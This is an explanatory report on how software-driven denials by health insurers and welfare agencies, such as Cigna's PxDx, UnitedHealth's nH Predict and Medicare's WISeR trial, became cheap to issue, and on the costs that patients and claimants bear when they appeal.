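# The Cost of Automated Denials and the Cost of Appealing Them

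## Automated decisions, appeals and the imbalance between them

Insurers, welfare agencies and online platforms decide enormous numbers of cases, and software now makes or prepares many of those decisions. A person who is refused can usually appeal, but the work falls on them. They have to find out what happened, collect evidence, write to the institution and wait. Lawyers and social scientists described this imbalance well before the current generation of AI, but automation has changed how large it is.

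*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Citron, gives an example set in Colorado, whose automated benefits system she studied. A sixty-year-old woman who receives food stamps, a federal benefit for buying groceries, tells her caseworker that she lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks and now lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can raise her allotment, and a temporary stay with a relative doesn't change this if it lasts under ninety days. The caseworker selects her living situation from a list on the screen and answers whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. The program classifies her as not homeless and calculates her food stamps on that basis, and the caseworker accepts the result.

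The woman is hypothetical, but the computer system and the question about begging were real. The caseworker may have misread her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have miswritten the ninety-day rule. She cannot find out, because the system kept no record that would show what went wrong, even to the state's own staff. Colorado needed only a few minutes of typing to make the decision. To overturn it, she would need a hearing, where she would have to reconstruct a calculation that nobody can show her.

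The general claim is that software has cut the cost of issuing a denial by more than the cost of appealing one. There is fairly direct support for the claim that denials have become cheaper to issue. American agencies turned to automation "notably to contain costs", according to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020). Florida cut the workforce of the department concerned by 43 percent after automating its benefits, Citron reports, and Texas projected that its system would let it cut 60 percent of its eligibility workers within two years. Those savings apply to approvals as well as refusals, but an approval normally ends the matter, while a person who is refused has to decide whether to appeal and bear the expense of doing so.

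Appealing a denial can take considerable work. In *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top*, Potter (2026) describes Donald Grant, whose surgery UnitedHealthcare had denied. He won approval after sending the parent company's chief executive an 11-page legal and medical appeal. Few patients could write such an appeal. But appealing may be getting easier, since patients can now use AI themselves, as Semuels (2026) explains in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*.

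### Terms

An *adverse decision* refuses, removes or reduces something a person asked for or had, such as a claim, a benefit or a post. An *automated decision* is one that software makes, even if a person then signs it without examining the case. A *wrongful denial* is an adverse decision that the institution's own rules would not support if correctly applied to the full facts. This definition is narrow, so an insurer that refuses a treatment its contract plainly excludes has not issued a wrongful denial, however harsh the contract. The denial issued to the woman in Colorado was wrongful because the federal rule covered her.

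Health insurers make many adverse decisions through *prior authorization*, a requirement that doctors get the insurer's approval before treatment. Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, describes a retired carpenter in Washington who chose Original Medicare, the health insurance that the US government runs for older people, to escape fights over prior authorization. He then learned that a private AI vendor would screen his spine injection first. A lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait.

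Someone who contests a decision usually begins with an *internal appeal*, which asks the institution to reconsider. *External review* puts the case before a body independent of the institution. The *appeal rate* is the share of adverse decisions that people formally contest, and the *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses in whole or in part. The two rates have different denominators, which causes much confusion. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrongful. Ten patients appeal and seven win, and all seven had been wrongfully denied. The appeal rate is 1 percent and the overturn rate is 70 percent, but 93 wrongful denials stand.

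### Three degrees of automation

In the most automated systems, software decides alone. In 2005, people in Florida had to apply for public assistance through an online form whose menu had no option for a relative claiming on a child's behalf, although state law entitled such relatives to apply. Eligibility workers could not overrule the form because there was no other way to apply. Florida eventually settled a legal challenge and agreed to repair the form, according to Citron.

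In the middle, software produces a result and a person approves it without examining the case. The Colorado caseworker did this, and journalists reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna were signing denials in batches. Formally, a person has made the decision, but the signature adds little because people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own judgment, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The signature can still matter in law. As Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) explain in *Conceptualising Contestability*, the explicit right to contest a decision in the European Union's data protection regulation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Institutions therefore have some reason to keep a person in the process even if that person doesn't read the case.

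In other systems, software only sorts cases and a human examines the ones it picks out. The American "No Fly" program worked roughly like this when Citron wrote. A program matched travelers' names against a watch list, and an airline employee or federal official then judged whether to pass the match on. Such sorting falls outside the definition of an automated decision, but it can still harm people. The program reportedly mislabeled about 1,500 travelers a week as terrorists, and innocent people missed flights while officials questioned them. Health insurers now use AI for a similar purpose, to help choose which patients to flag and which treatments to approve in advance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026).

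People who are refused often cannot tell which arrangement produced the refusal. Plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that by September 2026 the lawsuit had survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information. Ordinary claimants have no court-ordered disclosure when they decide whether to appeal.

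### Why correction waits for a complaint

An institution that handles many cases can check each decision for errors before issuing it, or it can wait until somebody objects, which is cheaper. For example, suppose a clinic bills Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for twelve sessions of a service when state policy generally covers ten. Some state computer systems pay for ten without checking whether exceptional circumstances would justify all twelve. If such circumstances exist, the clinic has to ask for a review.

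*Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every automated system come with a formal specification, a statement of the legal rules in a language that a program can check. An organization could check every decision against the specification, but this might slow the system considerably and use a lot of computing power. It may therefore prefer to check only the decisions that people contest, and accept the sanctions for any violations found. This is financially reasonable for the organization, but it works for the people affected only if those with wrong decisions complain.

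Many people have trouble appealing automated decisions. Lyons and colleagues cite findings that American states using algorithms have failed to tell people that a decision had been made, failed to explain it adequately, or given too little information about how to appeal. Better notices would help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Administrative Justice in Public Welfare Bureaucracies* draws on interviews with 28 welfare recipients whose agencies had sanctioned them for breaking work rules. Nearly all thought the sanction was wrong and knew they could appeal, yet welfare recipients in general rarely use appeal hearings. The sample is small and the study does not concern software, but it is evidence that people who don't appeal don't necessarily agree with the decision.

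Institutions do run their own checks, but they tend to look for errors that hurt the institution. A welfare office whose quality control counts only overpayments will teach its staff to avoid overpaying and to worry much less about underpaying. Similarly, Citron expects that officials would study the watch list's algorithm if it missed a terrorist, but probably not if it flagged a four-year-old. When Colorado's computer overpaid food stamps by more than ten million dollars, the federal government sought repayment from the state. The people it underpaid had to rely on a nonprofit law center to bring a class action.

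### Repeat players and obscure procedures

Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the best-known account of why such contests are unequal, predates all of these systems. It divides the parties to legal disputes by how often they take part. A one-shotter, such as the victim of a car accident, rarely uses the legal system. A repeat player, such as an insurance company, handles many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can afford to pursue its long-run interests. Repeat players write the form contracts. They keep specialists on hand, so each new case costs them little to start, and they can accept a loss in one case to do better on average. They can also settle cases that might set an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to set a favorable one.

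One-shotters often have claims too large to risk losing, or so small that enforcing them costs more than they are worth. Galanter's examples of individuals with claims against repeat players include the welfare client facing an agency and the injury victim facing an insurer. In a footnote he wonders whether the most successful repeat players are those "whose antagonists opt for resignation". Those disputes never reach court. His scheme fits mass denials closely, though he called the essay speculative and conceded that a welfare client, who expects another check the next month, is not a pure one-shotter.

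A repeat player can come out ahead without ill will. In 1984 the political scientist Michael Lipsky described a more deliberate, or at least more convenient, practice that he called bureaucratic disentitlement. Public authorities reduce what they owe through obscure administrative actions and omissions rather than openly changing the law, so nobody has to answer for the cut. Gary Blasi applied the idea to General Relief, Los Angeles County's last-resort cash aid, in *Litigation Strategies for Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement* (1987–88).

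The county was refusing homeless applicants who had no birth certificate or driver's license. Its welfare workers told interviewers that the county enforced this requirement more or less strictly depending on demand. On December 12, 1983, a telephone survey found 206 vacancies in the hotels that accepted the county's lodging vouchers. Eight days later a court barred the county from using the requirement to withhold emergency shelter, and in the first week of January fewer than twelve vacancies remained. One developmentally disabled applicant had an experienced advocate who spent more than a hundred hours on his case, and the county still turned him down repeatedly. The January count rests on the personal knowledge of Blasi, who was one of the lawyers suing the county. A senior welfare official, whose account is harder to discount, said publicly in 1984 that the county had designed its application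 process to exclude people.

### Due process and the price of an expert

Citron extended the problem to automated decisions, focusing on due process, the constitutional guarantee that American government must give people notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away their liberty or property, which includes many government benefits. She argued that people have little to say at a hearing if the notice gives no reasons, and that hearing officers who are impartial between human witnesses probably still favor the computer. The second point is a prediction based on research on automation bias; she did not measure how hearing officers behave.

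Her most original argument concerns cost. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by applying a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy from an extra safeguard against the government's interests, including the expense. In 1975, for example, the Court refused full hearings to nine students facing short suspensions. Schools could have afforded hearings for those nine, but they would have had to pay for a full hearing in every later suspension too.

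Hiring an expert to read a program's code follows the opposite pattern, with one large expense at the start and almost no added cost for each later case the repaired program decides. Let *F* be the expert's fee, *b* the value of a correct decision to one person and *n* the number of people the faulty rule would hurt. A court looking at a single appeal compares *F* with *b*, when the sensible comparison is with *n* × *b*. Suppose the fee is $50,000 and the rule would cost each affected family $500 in food stamps. The fee is far more than one family would lose, but a thousand families would lose $500,000. Citron concluded that courts would usually refuse the expert, because they would count the full cost and only a small part of the benefit.

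### What automation adds

Welfare applicants in the 1970s already faced clerks' mistakes and slow hearings. Software first changed what happened when no one acted. By the late 1980s, Los Angeles County had a computer that ended people's relief without human intervention. It mailed the termination notice and alerted a caseworker at the same time, and the aid stopped unless the caseworker stepped in to prevent a mistake. The county expected to save nearly $10 million, even though it also expected 75 to 80 percent of those it cut off to reapply at once, according to testimony that Blasi cites. If that forecast was right, the savings had to come from interrupted payments to those who reapplied and from the minority who did not.

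Software also repeats a single mistake across many cases, whereas a clerk who misunderstands a rule harms only one caseload. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into Colorado's system, and these rules produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One rule imposed financial limits that had no basis in law, and the system used it to refuse Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer. A Denver newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and the programmers corrected the rule in March 2007. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 percent before the system went live to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent.

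Investigators could find Colorado's bad rules because people had written them down. Such rules may become harder to find as agencies adopt AI. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that understaffed state agencies are experimenting with AI for administering benefits, and that one claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If a system has learned a rule wrongly, an expert may have no faulty line of code to point to.

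Supporters of automation are right that a program applies the same rule to everyone, and that a correction to it reaches every later claimant at almost no cost, which retraining clerks could not match. But an appeal seldom leads to a correction. Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* describes people who lose Medicaid care at home and go through a burdensome hearing, with little free legal help, to get it back. Even when they win, the algorithm stays the same, and the next person with the same needs has to go through the same process.

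## What a denial costs the institution that issues it

Denying a medical claim used to be expensive for American insurers. Someone entered the claim into the company's system, a nurse screened it, and a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviewed it. Former insurance executives told the news organization ProPublica that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Many tests cost no more than that, so paying a small claim was cheaper than checking whether the insurer owed it.

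### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, removed most of that cost more than a decade ago with a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. ProPublica described it in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who said his group had built something similar at UnitedHealthcare, led the design team, which listed the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for particular illnesses.

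A claim reaches PxDx after the patient has had the treatment. Software compares the procedure with the diagnosis, and if they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software sends the claim to a medical director, who signs the denial electronically in a batch with many others. According to the former employees, the doctor never opens the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said that fifty denials took ten seconds.

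Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take twenty hours at that speed. Assuming an hour of a doctor's time costs Cigna $300, the medical review behind each denial cost ten cents.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim, without looking at patients' files, for a test of the autonomic nervous system that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At a few hundred dollars per denial, the old process would have cost more than it saved. The officials also warned of "a negative customer experience" and higher out-of-pocket costs for patients,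 but Cigna added the test. In another document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Muney, who designed the system, has the impression that it has saved billions of dollars overall, but the documented estimate for the nerve test is far smaller.

A denial that costs little to issue isn't necessarily wrongful. Muney says that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for care that could harm patients. But a pair of codes leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in 2021 because his doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have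 documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. His denial was wrongful, but the internal figures cannot show how many of the others were.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care, because the review comes after treatment. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which Cigna filed jointly with patients suing it, the company says that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they approve a denial. It also calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other figure. In its formal answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically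 necessary.

The argument about speed holds for claims that would otherwise have waited for a reviewer, but it is less convincing for the nerve test, which Cigna had been paying for without any review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, made the same objection, saying that the company had been paying these claims and then stopped.

The patients' lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in 2023 and is still far from a verdict. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of it proceed. The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. Drozd rejected that reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms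 to deny health claims* (2025). He was ruling only on whether the patients had a plausible claim.

Drozd also dismissed the demand for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims after Cigna said it had never run their bills through PxDx. The surviving claims concern Cigna's duty to run health plans in their members' interest and California's unfair competition law. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed giving the patients until October 29, 2026, to request class certification, which would let them represent everyone affected, and ending briefing on the request in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

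### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx handles bills of a few hundred dollars, while nH Predict, a tool used at UnitedHealth, concerns weeks of nursing care. nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for roughly $2.5 billion. It serves Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many older Americans receive Medicare benefits. Potter reports that when a patient leaves the hospital for a skilled nursing facility, nH Predict compares the patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. It also estimates how far the patient will recover, how much therapy that will take, and what help they will need at home.

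According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, reviews the patient's stay periodically and uses nH Predict's estimate to help choose the review dates. At each review, the coordinator either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. The company says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

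The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* allege that the prediction replaced the doctors' judgment. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the industry, also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. Even if naviHealth averaged stays over many patients, the target left coordinators little room to disagree with the software.

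The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A coordinator could schedule a review for the day the predicted stay ends, and a doctor could then read the file and end coverage without looking at nH Predict. The company's description of its doctors would be accurate even though the tool had influenced when coverage ended. The coordinators' targets therefore matter as much as anything the medical directors did.

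There is some evidence that denials rose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer adopted the nH Predict software at the same time as it brought in naviHealth to manage this care, so we can't separate their effects from the increase alone. The complaint's widely quoted 90 percent error rate doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only denials that someone challenged.

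In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the claims for breach of contract, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare honored its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the pay and evaluation of care coordinators, but not the source code. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and estimated that the case would be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. No court has decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose coverage. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit.

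### How many insurers use AI, and what the doctor's signature adds

The best figures on how widely insurers use AI come from a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of American state regulators. The survey covered 93 large health insurers in 16 states, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Eighty-four percent of these insurers used AI for some operational purpose. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 percent used it for prior authorization and 44 percent for deciding claims.

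These percentages are a poor guide to denials. An insurer that uses AI only to approve straightforward requests counts as a user, while one that denies claims in bulk with a simple list may not. Cigna says that PxDx is not AI and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025). A lawyer at the National Health Law Program told the outlet that very simple rule-based programs cause much of the harm. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether AI has made insurers' decisions better or worse. Mello complains that insurers claim to be wrongly vilified but have not shared the information that would prove it.

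The law requires many insurers to have a medical professional review each denial. Mello and colleagues worry that this review is often "toothless", because reviewers may lack the time, relevant expertise or incentive to disagree. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, which would give them little incentive to slow down. When AI assembles the evidence and writes a summary, it can also suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has formed a view. Even a doctor who spends ten minutes on a case may then not judge it independently, and could miss whatever the summary left out.

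Proper review would also bring back the expense that the software removed. At ten minutes each, 300,000 denials would take 50,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for roughly 150 doctors. Muney, who regards such review as waste, said in defending PxDx that examining each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. If he is right about the cost, an insurer that had to examine these claims properly would probably go back to paying many of them.

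### Who gains when a denial stands

If nobody overturns a denial, someone other than the insurer bears the cost of the care. That may be the doctor or laboratory rather than the patient. Cigna points out that most of its contracts with in-network doctors forbid them to bill patients for the difference. The insurer doesn't always keep the saving. Many large employers fund their workers' health plans themselves and pay a company like Cigna to run them. The employer then saves first, and Cigna has a cheaper service to sell. A Medicare Advantage plan has a more direct interest, because Medicare pays it a set amount for each member and the plan keeps what it doesn't spend on nursing care. Muney argues that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unneeded care, but that argument applies only to correct denials, since a wrongful denial just moves the bill to someone else.

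Medicare is testing a payment scheme that ties a reviewer's income to refusals. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It requires prior authorization for more than a dozen procedures in Original Medicare, including the type of spinal injection in Terzo's account of the retired carpenter. Private technology companies review the requests and may use AI.

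Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that each company receives a percentage of the savings attributed to its work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the calculation of those savings starts from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead paid the cost of their reviews, so they don't earn more by denying requests.

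The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, added safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, companies with poor quality scores earn less, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The last rule is sensible, but a company loses nothing under it when a patient accepts a wrongful denial instead of appealing.

CMS has a serious reason for trying this. Original Medicare pays for each service separately, which can encourage doctors to order too many. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticizing the program. CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud or waste, or of little value to patients, and cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25 percent of American health spending.

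The trial's first months went badly. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that some doctors and patients called it "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records and received about 1,000 pages. According to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), they show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. The group campaigns for limits on automated government decisions, so its summary deserves some caution, but it also published the records. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages.

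The later release contains letters in which CMS complains about four of the six companies. In February 2026 it told Genzeon, which reviews requests in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although Genzeon was supposed to decide within three. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that doctors and patients had received no decision letters. In March it questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start.

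As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. Delays are better documented. In an April survey of 16 Washington State hospitals, procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved, and hospitals had hired staff to handle the paperwork. The program's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering its repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, and the temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11, 2026.

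### Is a denial nearly free?

Before any appeal, each additional denial through PxDx cost Cigna almost nothing. Cigna had already paid for the software and the coverage policies behind it, so another denial took about a second of a doctor's time and a letter. The full cost of running such a system is higher, and some of it comes years later.

Appeals are the most predictable cost of a denial. Suppose that 5 percent of the 17,800 patients refused the nerve test appealed, as Cigna expected for PxDx denials in general, and that each appeal cost the company $300 to handle. The 890 appeals would cost $267,000. If every appeal succeeded, Cigna would also have to pay about $120,000 for the tests. It would still keep roughly $2 million of the $2.4 million. Cigna probably lost money on van Terheyden's case, since it eventually paid for the test after a second doctor and an outside reviewer had examined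 the file. A few cases like his make little difference to the total when thousands of other denials go uncontested.

Denials cost naviHealth money. The company employs about 2,300 clinicians, including some 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors, who train for eight to twelve weeks when they join. It says denying care takes more work than approving it, because a coordinator can approve care alone but must involve a doctor to deny it. A staff this large would make no sense for reviewing $350 blood tests, but it can pay for itself when each decision concerns days or weeks in a nursing facility. The software helps the staff choose when to review a case.

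Lawsuits are expensive too. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in *Kisting-Leung*, and UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 in *Lokken* before the court ordered it to provide more. The damages could matter more than the lawyers' fees. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the patients suing UnitedHealth propose to measure part of their loss by how much they overpaid for their insurance. If the court accepts this, the company could owe money that no appeals process would make it pay, including to people who never appealed a denial.

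So far, though, the law has been a weak deterrent. Federal law has blocked many of the claims, and patients can struggle to prove that a program handled their case. Cigna introduced PxDx more than a decade before anyone sued over it in *Kisting-Leung*. A former executive who helped conceive the system said his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it.

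Damage to an insurer's reputation is harder to price. Cigna's officials expected customers to dislike the nerve-test denials and went ahead anyway. That may have been a reasonable risk, because Americans who get insurance through work usually can't change insurers without changing plans or jobs, and consumers already rate health insurers among the least trusted in the health care system.

Automation also makes approvals cheap. Between 2019 and 2023, Medicare Advantage plans granted over 93 percent of prior authorization requests. Mello and colleagues see an obvious use for AI in approving the clear cases at once, which would spare patients a wait and give human reviewers more time for the difficult ones. This helps patients who already need permission. It helps much less where the insurer used to pay without asking, as Cigna did for the nerve test, because approval there already cost almost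 nothing, and software made it affordable to start refusing. WISeR is similar in that most doctors in Original Medicare could treat the patient first and bill afterward until 2026, so even an instant approval adds a step.

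## What an appeal costs the person who files it

Cigna expected about 95 percent of patients not to appeal a PxDx denial. Some presumably agreed with the decision, but appealing is also hard work, as ProPublica found when it followed one family's case from the first denial to the last review.

In early 2024 a software engineer in North Carolina, whom ProPublica calls L, survived two suicide attempts in eleven days. His insurer, Highmark Blue Cross Blue Shield, approved his stay at a psychiatric facility near his home. He got worse there, and his wife, Teressa Sutton-Schulman, took him to a clinic in Houston. A week later Highmark declined to pay for the first facility, saying the care had not been medically necessary, which left a balance of $30,599.69. Three more denials followed. In one, Highmark refused to cover hospital treatment for a colon infection because "your newborn" did not meet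 the criteria for admission, although the patient was L, who was 52.

### Three kinds of burden

Researchers call the work that a denial letter creates "administrative burden." *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to get it. Compliance costs come from filling in forms, supplying documents and answering officials' demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of lost control over one's affairs.

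The three wrote about government programs. In the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze* (2025), Miranda Yaver, the health policy scholar who criticized WISeR, applies their framework to private insurers. A patient has to learn why the insurer refused coverage and whether an appeal is possible, then prepare and file the appeal, usually while worrying about an illness and a bill.

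Moynihan and colleagues don't consider burdens bad in themselves. An insurer can hardly reconsider a case without evidence, which somebody has to supply. But they warn that small burdens can have large effects, because people put off unpleasant tasks and tend to stay with the default. Both habits discourage appeals, since the effort comes now, the money may come in several months, and the denial stands if the patient does nothing.

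### The letter and the claim file

According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS (2022), a denial notice must give the reason for the denial, including the plan provision or clinical judgment behind it, describe any further information the patient needs to supply, and explain how to appeal. This information can be hard to find. In L's case, the instructions for an external appeal were on page seven of one letter. Kimberly Cammarata, who runs Maryland's office for helping patients with appeals, told ProPublica that many letters mention a right to an external appeal without explaining exactly where to send it.

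An insurer must help patients in a language other than English only if at least 10 percent of people in their county are literate in that language alone. A patient who reads only Vietnamese and lives in a county where few others speak the language may need to find a translator before learning what the insurer refused.

Many people go no further because they don't know they can. In a 2023 survey by KFF, a health policy research organization, only 40 percent of insured consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Another 51 percent were unsure, and 9 percent thought they did not, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (KFF, 2026). Awareness was lower, at 34 percent, among people who buy their own insurance through the marketplaces set up under the 2010 Affordable Care Act, even though the act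 guarantees them outside review of certain denials.

To make the right to appeal easier to find, Connecticut has required insurers since 2023 to print information about getting help in a box on the front page of denial letters. Over the next two years, more than 40 percent of referrals to the state's healthcare advocate came from people who had received the new letters. That figure may include people who would have found the office anyway, but officials noticed the letters' effect almost at once.

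Sutton-Schulman learned about external review by reading Highmark's coverage booklet from start to finish. She had trained as a paralegal, and she began to log every call, letter and bill.

Advocates advise patients to ask for their claim file before appealing. The file contains what the insurer used to reach its decision, which can include case notes, internal correspondence and recordings of phone calls. Some patients have won by obtaining recordings in which the insurer's staff introduced an error. Insurers should supply the file within 30 days, but according to ProPublica's *Claim File Helper*, many people waited one to three months and some never received it. Insurers have also demanded subpoenas they had no right to require, or mistaken the request for an appeal.

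These delays matter because appeals have a deadline. KFF's *I was denied coverage for a health service/prescription drug* (2025) explains that members of plans that comply with the Affordable Care Act have at least 180 days to file an internal appeal. Someone who waits three months for the file may have used half of that time before starting to write the appeal. Sutton-Schulman found that billing codes and denial reasons she needed had disappeared from Highmark's website, and the company would not give her L's medical records even though he had signed a release.

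### The doctor's letter

An appeal over medical necessity usually requires a doctor to explain why the patient needed the treatment. Some doctors write a letter of support and others file the whole appeal, but either way the patient depends on the doctor to make time for it.

In a December 2025 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, the physicians and their staff spent an average of 13 hours a week on prior authorization and completed 40 requests, according to Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026). That is about 20 minutes per request, whether or not the insurer objects. Disputes take longer. In a national survey of oncology trainees cited in *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, 40 percent spent more than half an hour on each appeal. For children with inflammatory bowel disease, *National perspectives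 of barriers by insurance and pharmacy benefit managers* reports a median of three hours of administrative work to deal with obstacles to treatment.

Doctors therefore give up too. Asked why they didn't appeal, 59 percent of the physicians in the AMA survey said experience had taught them it wouldn't work, 52 percent said they lacked the staff time, and 49 percent said the patient couldn't wait. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization, and its figures are doctors' own estimates, so the hours are approximate. Still, a patient with a strong case can apparently lose at this step because the clinic doesn't have the staff time to appeal.

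Two psychiatrists were willing to write letters for L. Sutton-Schulman combined the letters with research on suicidal thinking and records from eight medical providers. The resulting appeal was nearly 200 pages long, with numbered headings and a glossary of diagnosis codes.

### Waiting, then starting again

The insurer has 30 days to rule on an appeal about care the patient hasn't yet received and 60 days if the patient has already received it. Urgent cases move faster. Some plans then require a second internal appeal. Sutton-Schulman spent these months calling Highmark, and on her 18th call she was disputing whether it had sent her a crucial letter. Some of the fax numbers she had for Highmark were wrong. She won payment for the first facility and for L's first week in Houston, but Highmark would not pay for the other four weeks, which had cost more than $70,000.

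Patients typically have four months after the insurer's final refusal to request an external review, according to HHS. The review costs them at most $25, the reviewer generally decides within 45 to 60 days, and the insurer must accept the decision. But federal rules mostly limit external review to denials that involve medical judgment, surprise bills or the retroactive cancellation of coverage. On the federal marketplace, medical necessity accounts for only 5 percent of the reasons insurers report for denying in-network claims, so most of those denials probably don't qualify.

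When Sutton-Schulman complained to Pennsylvania's insurance department, it wrongly told her that her case was ineligible. Highmark eventually agreed to a review but gave her less than two hours to file before a 5 p.m. deadline, which she met by email at 4:34.

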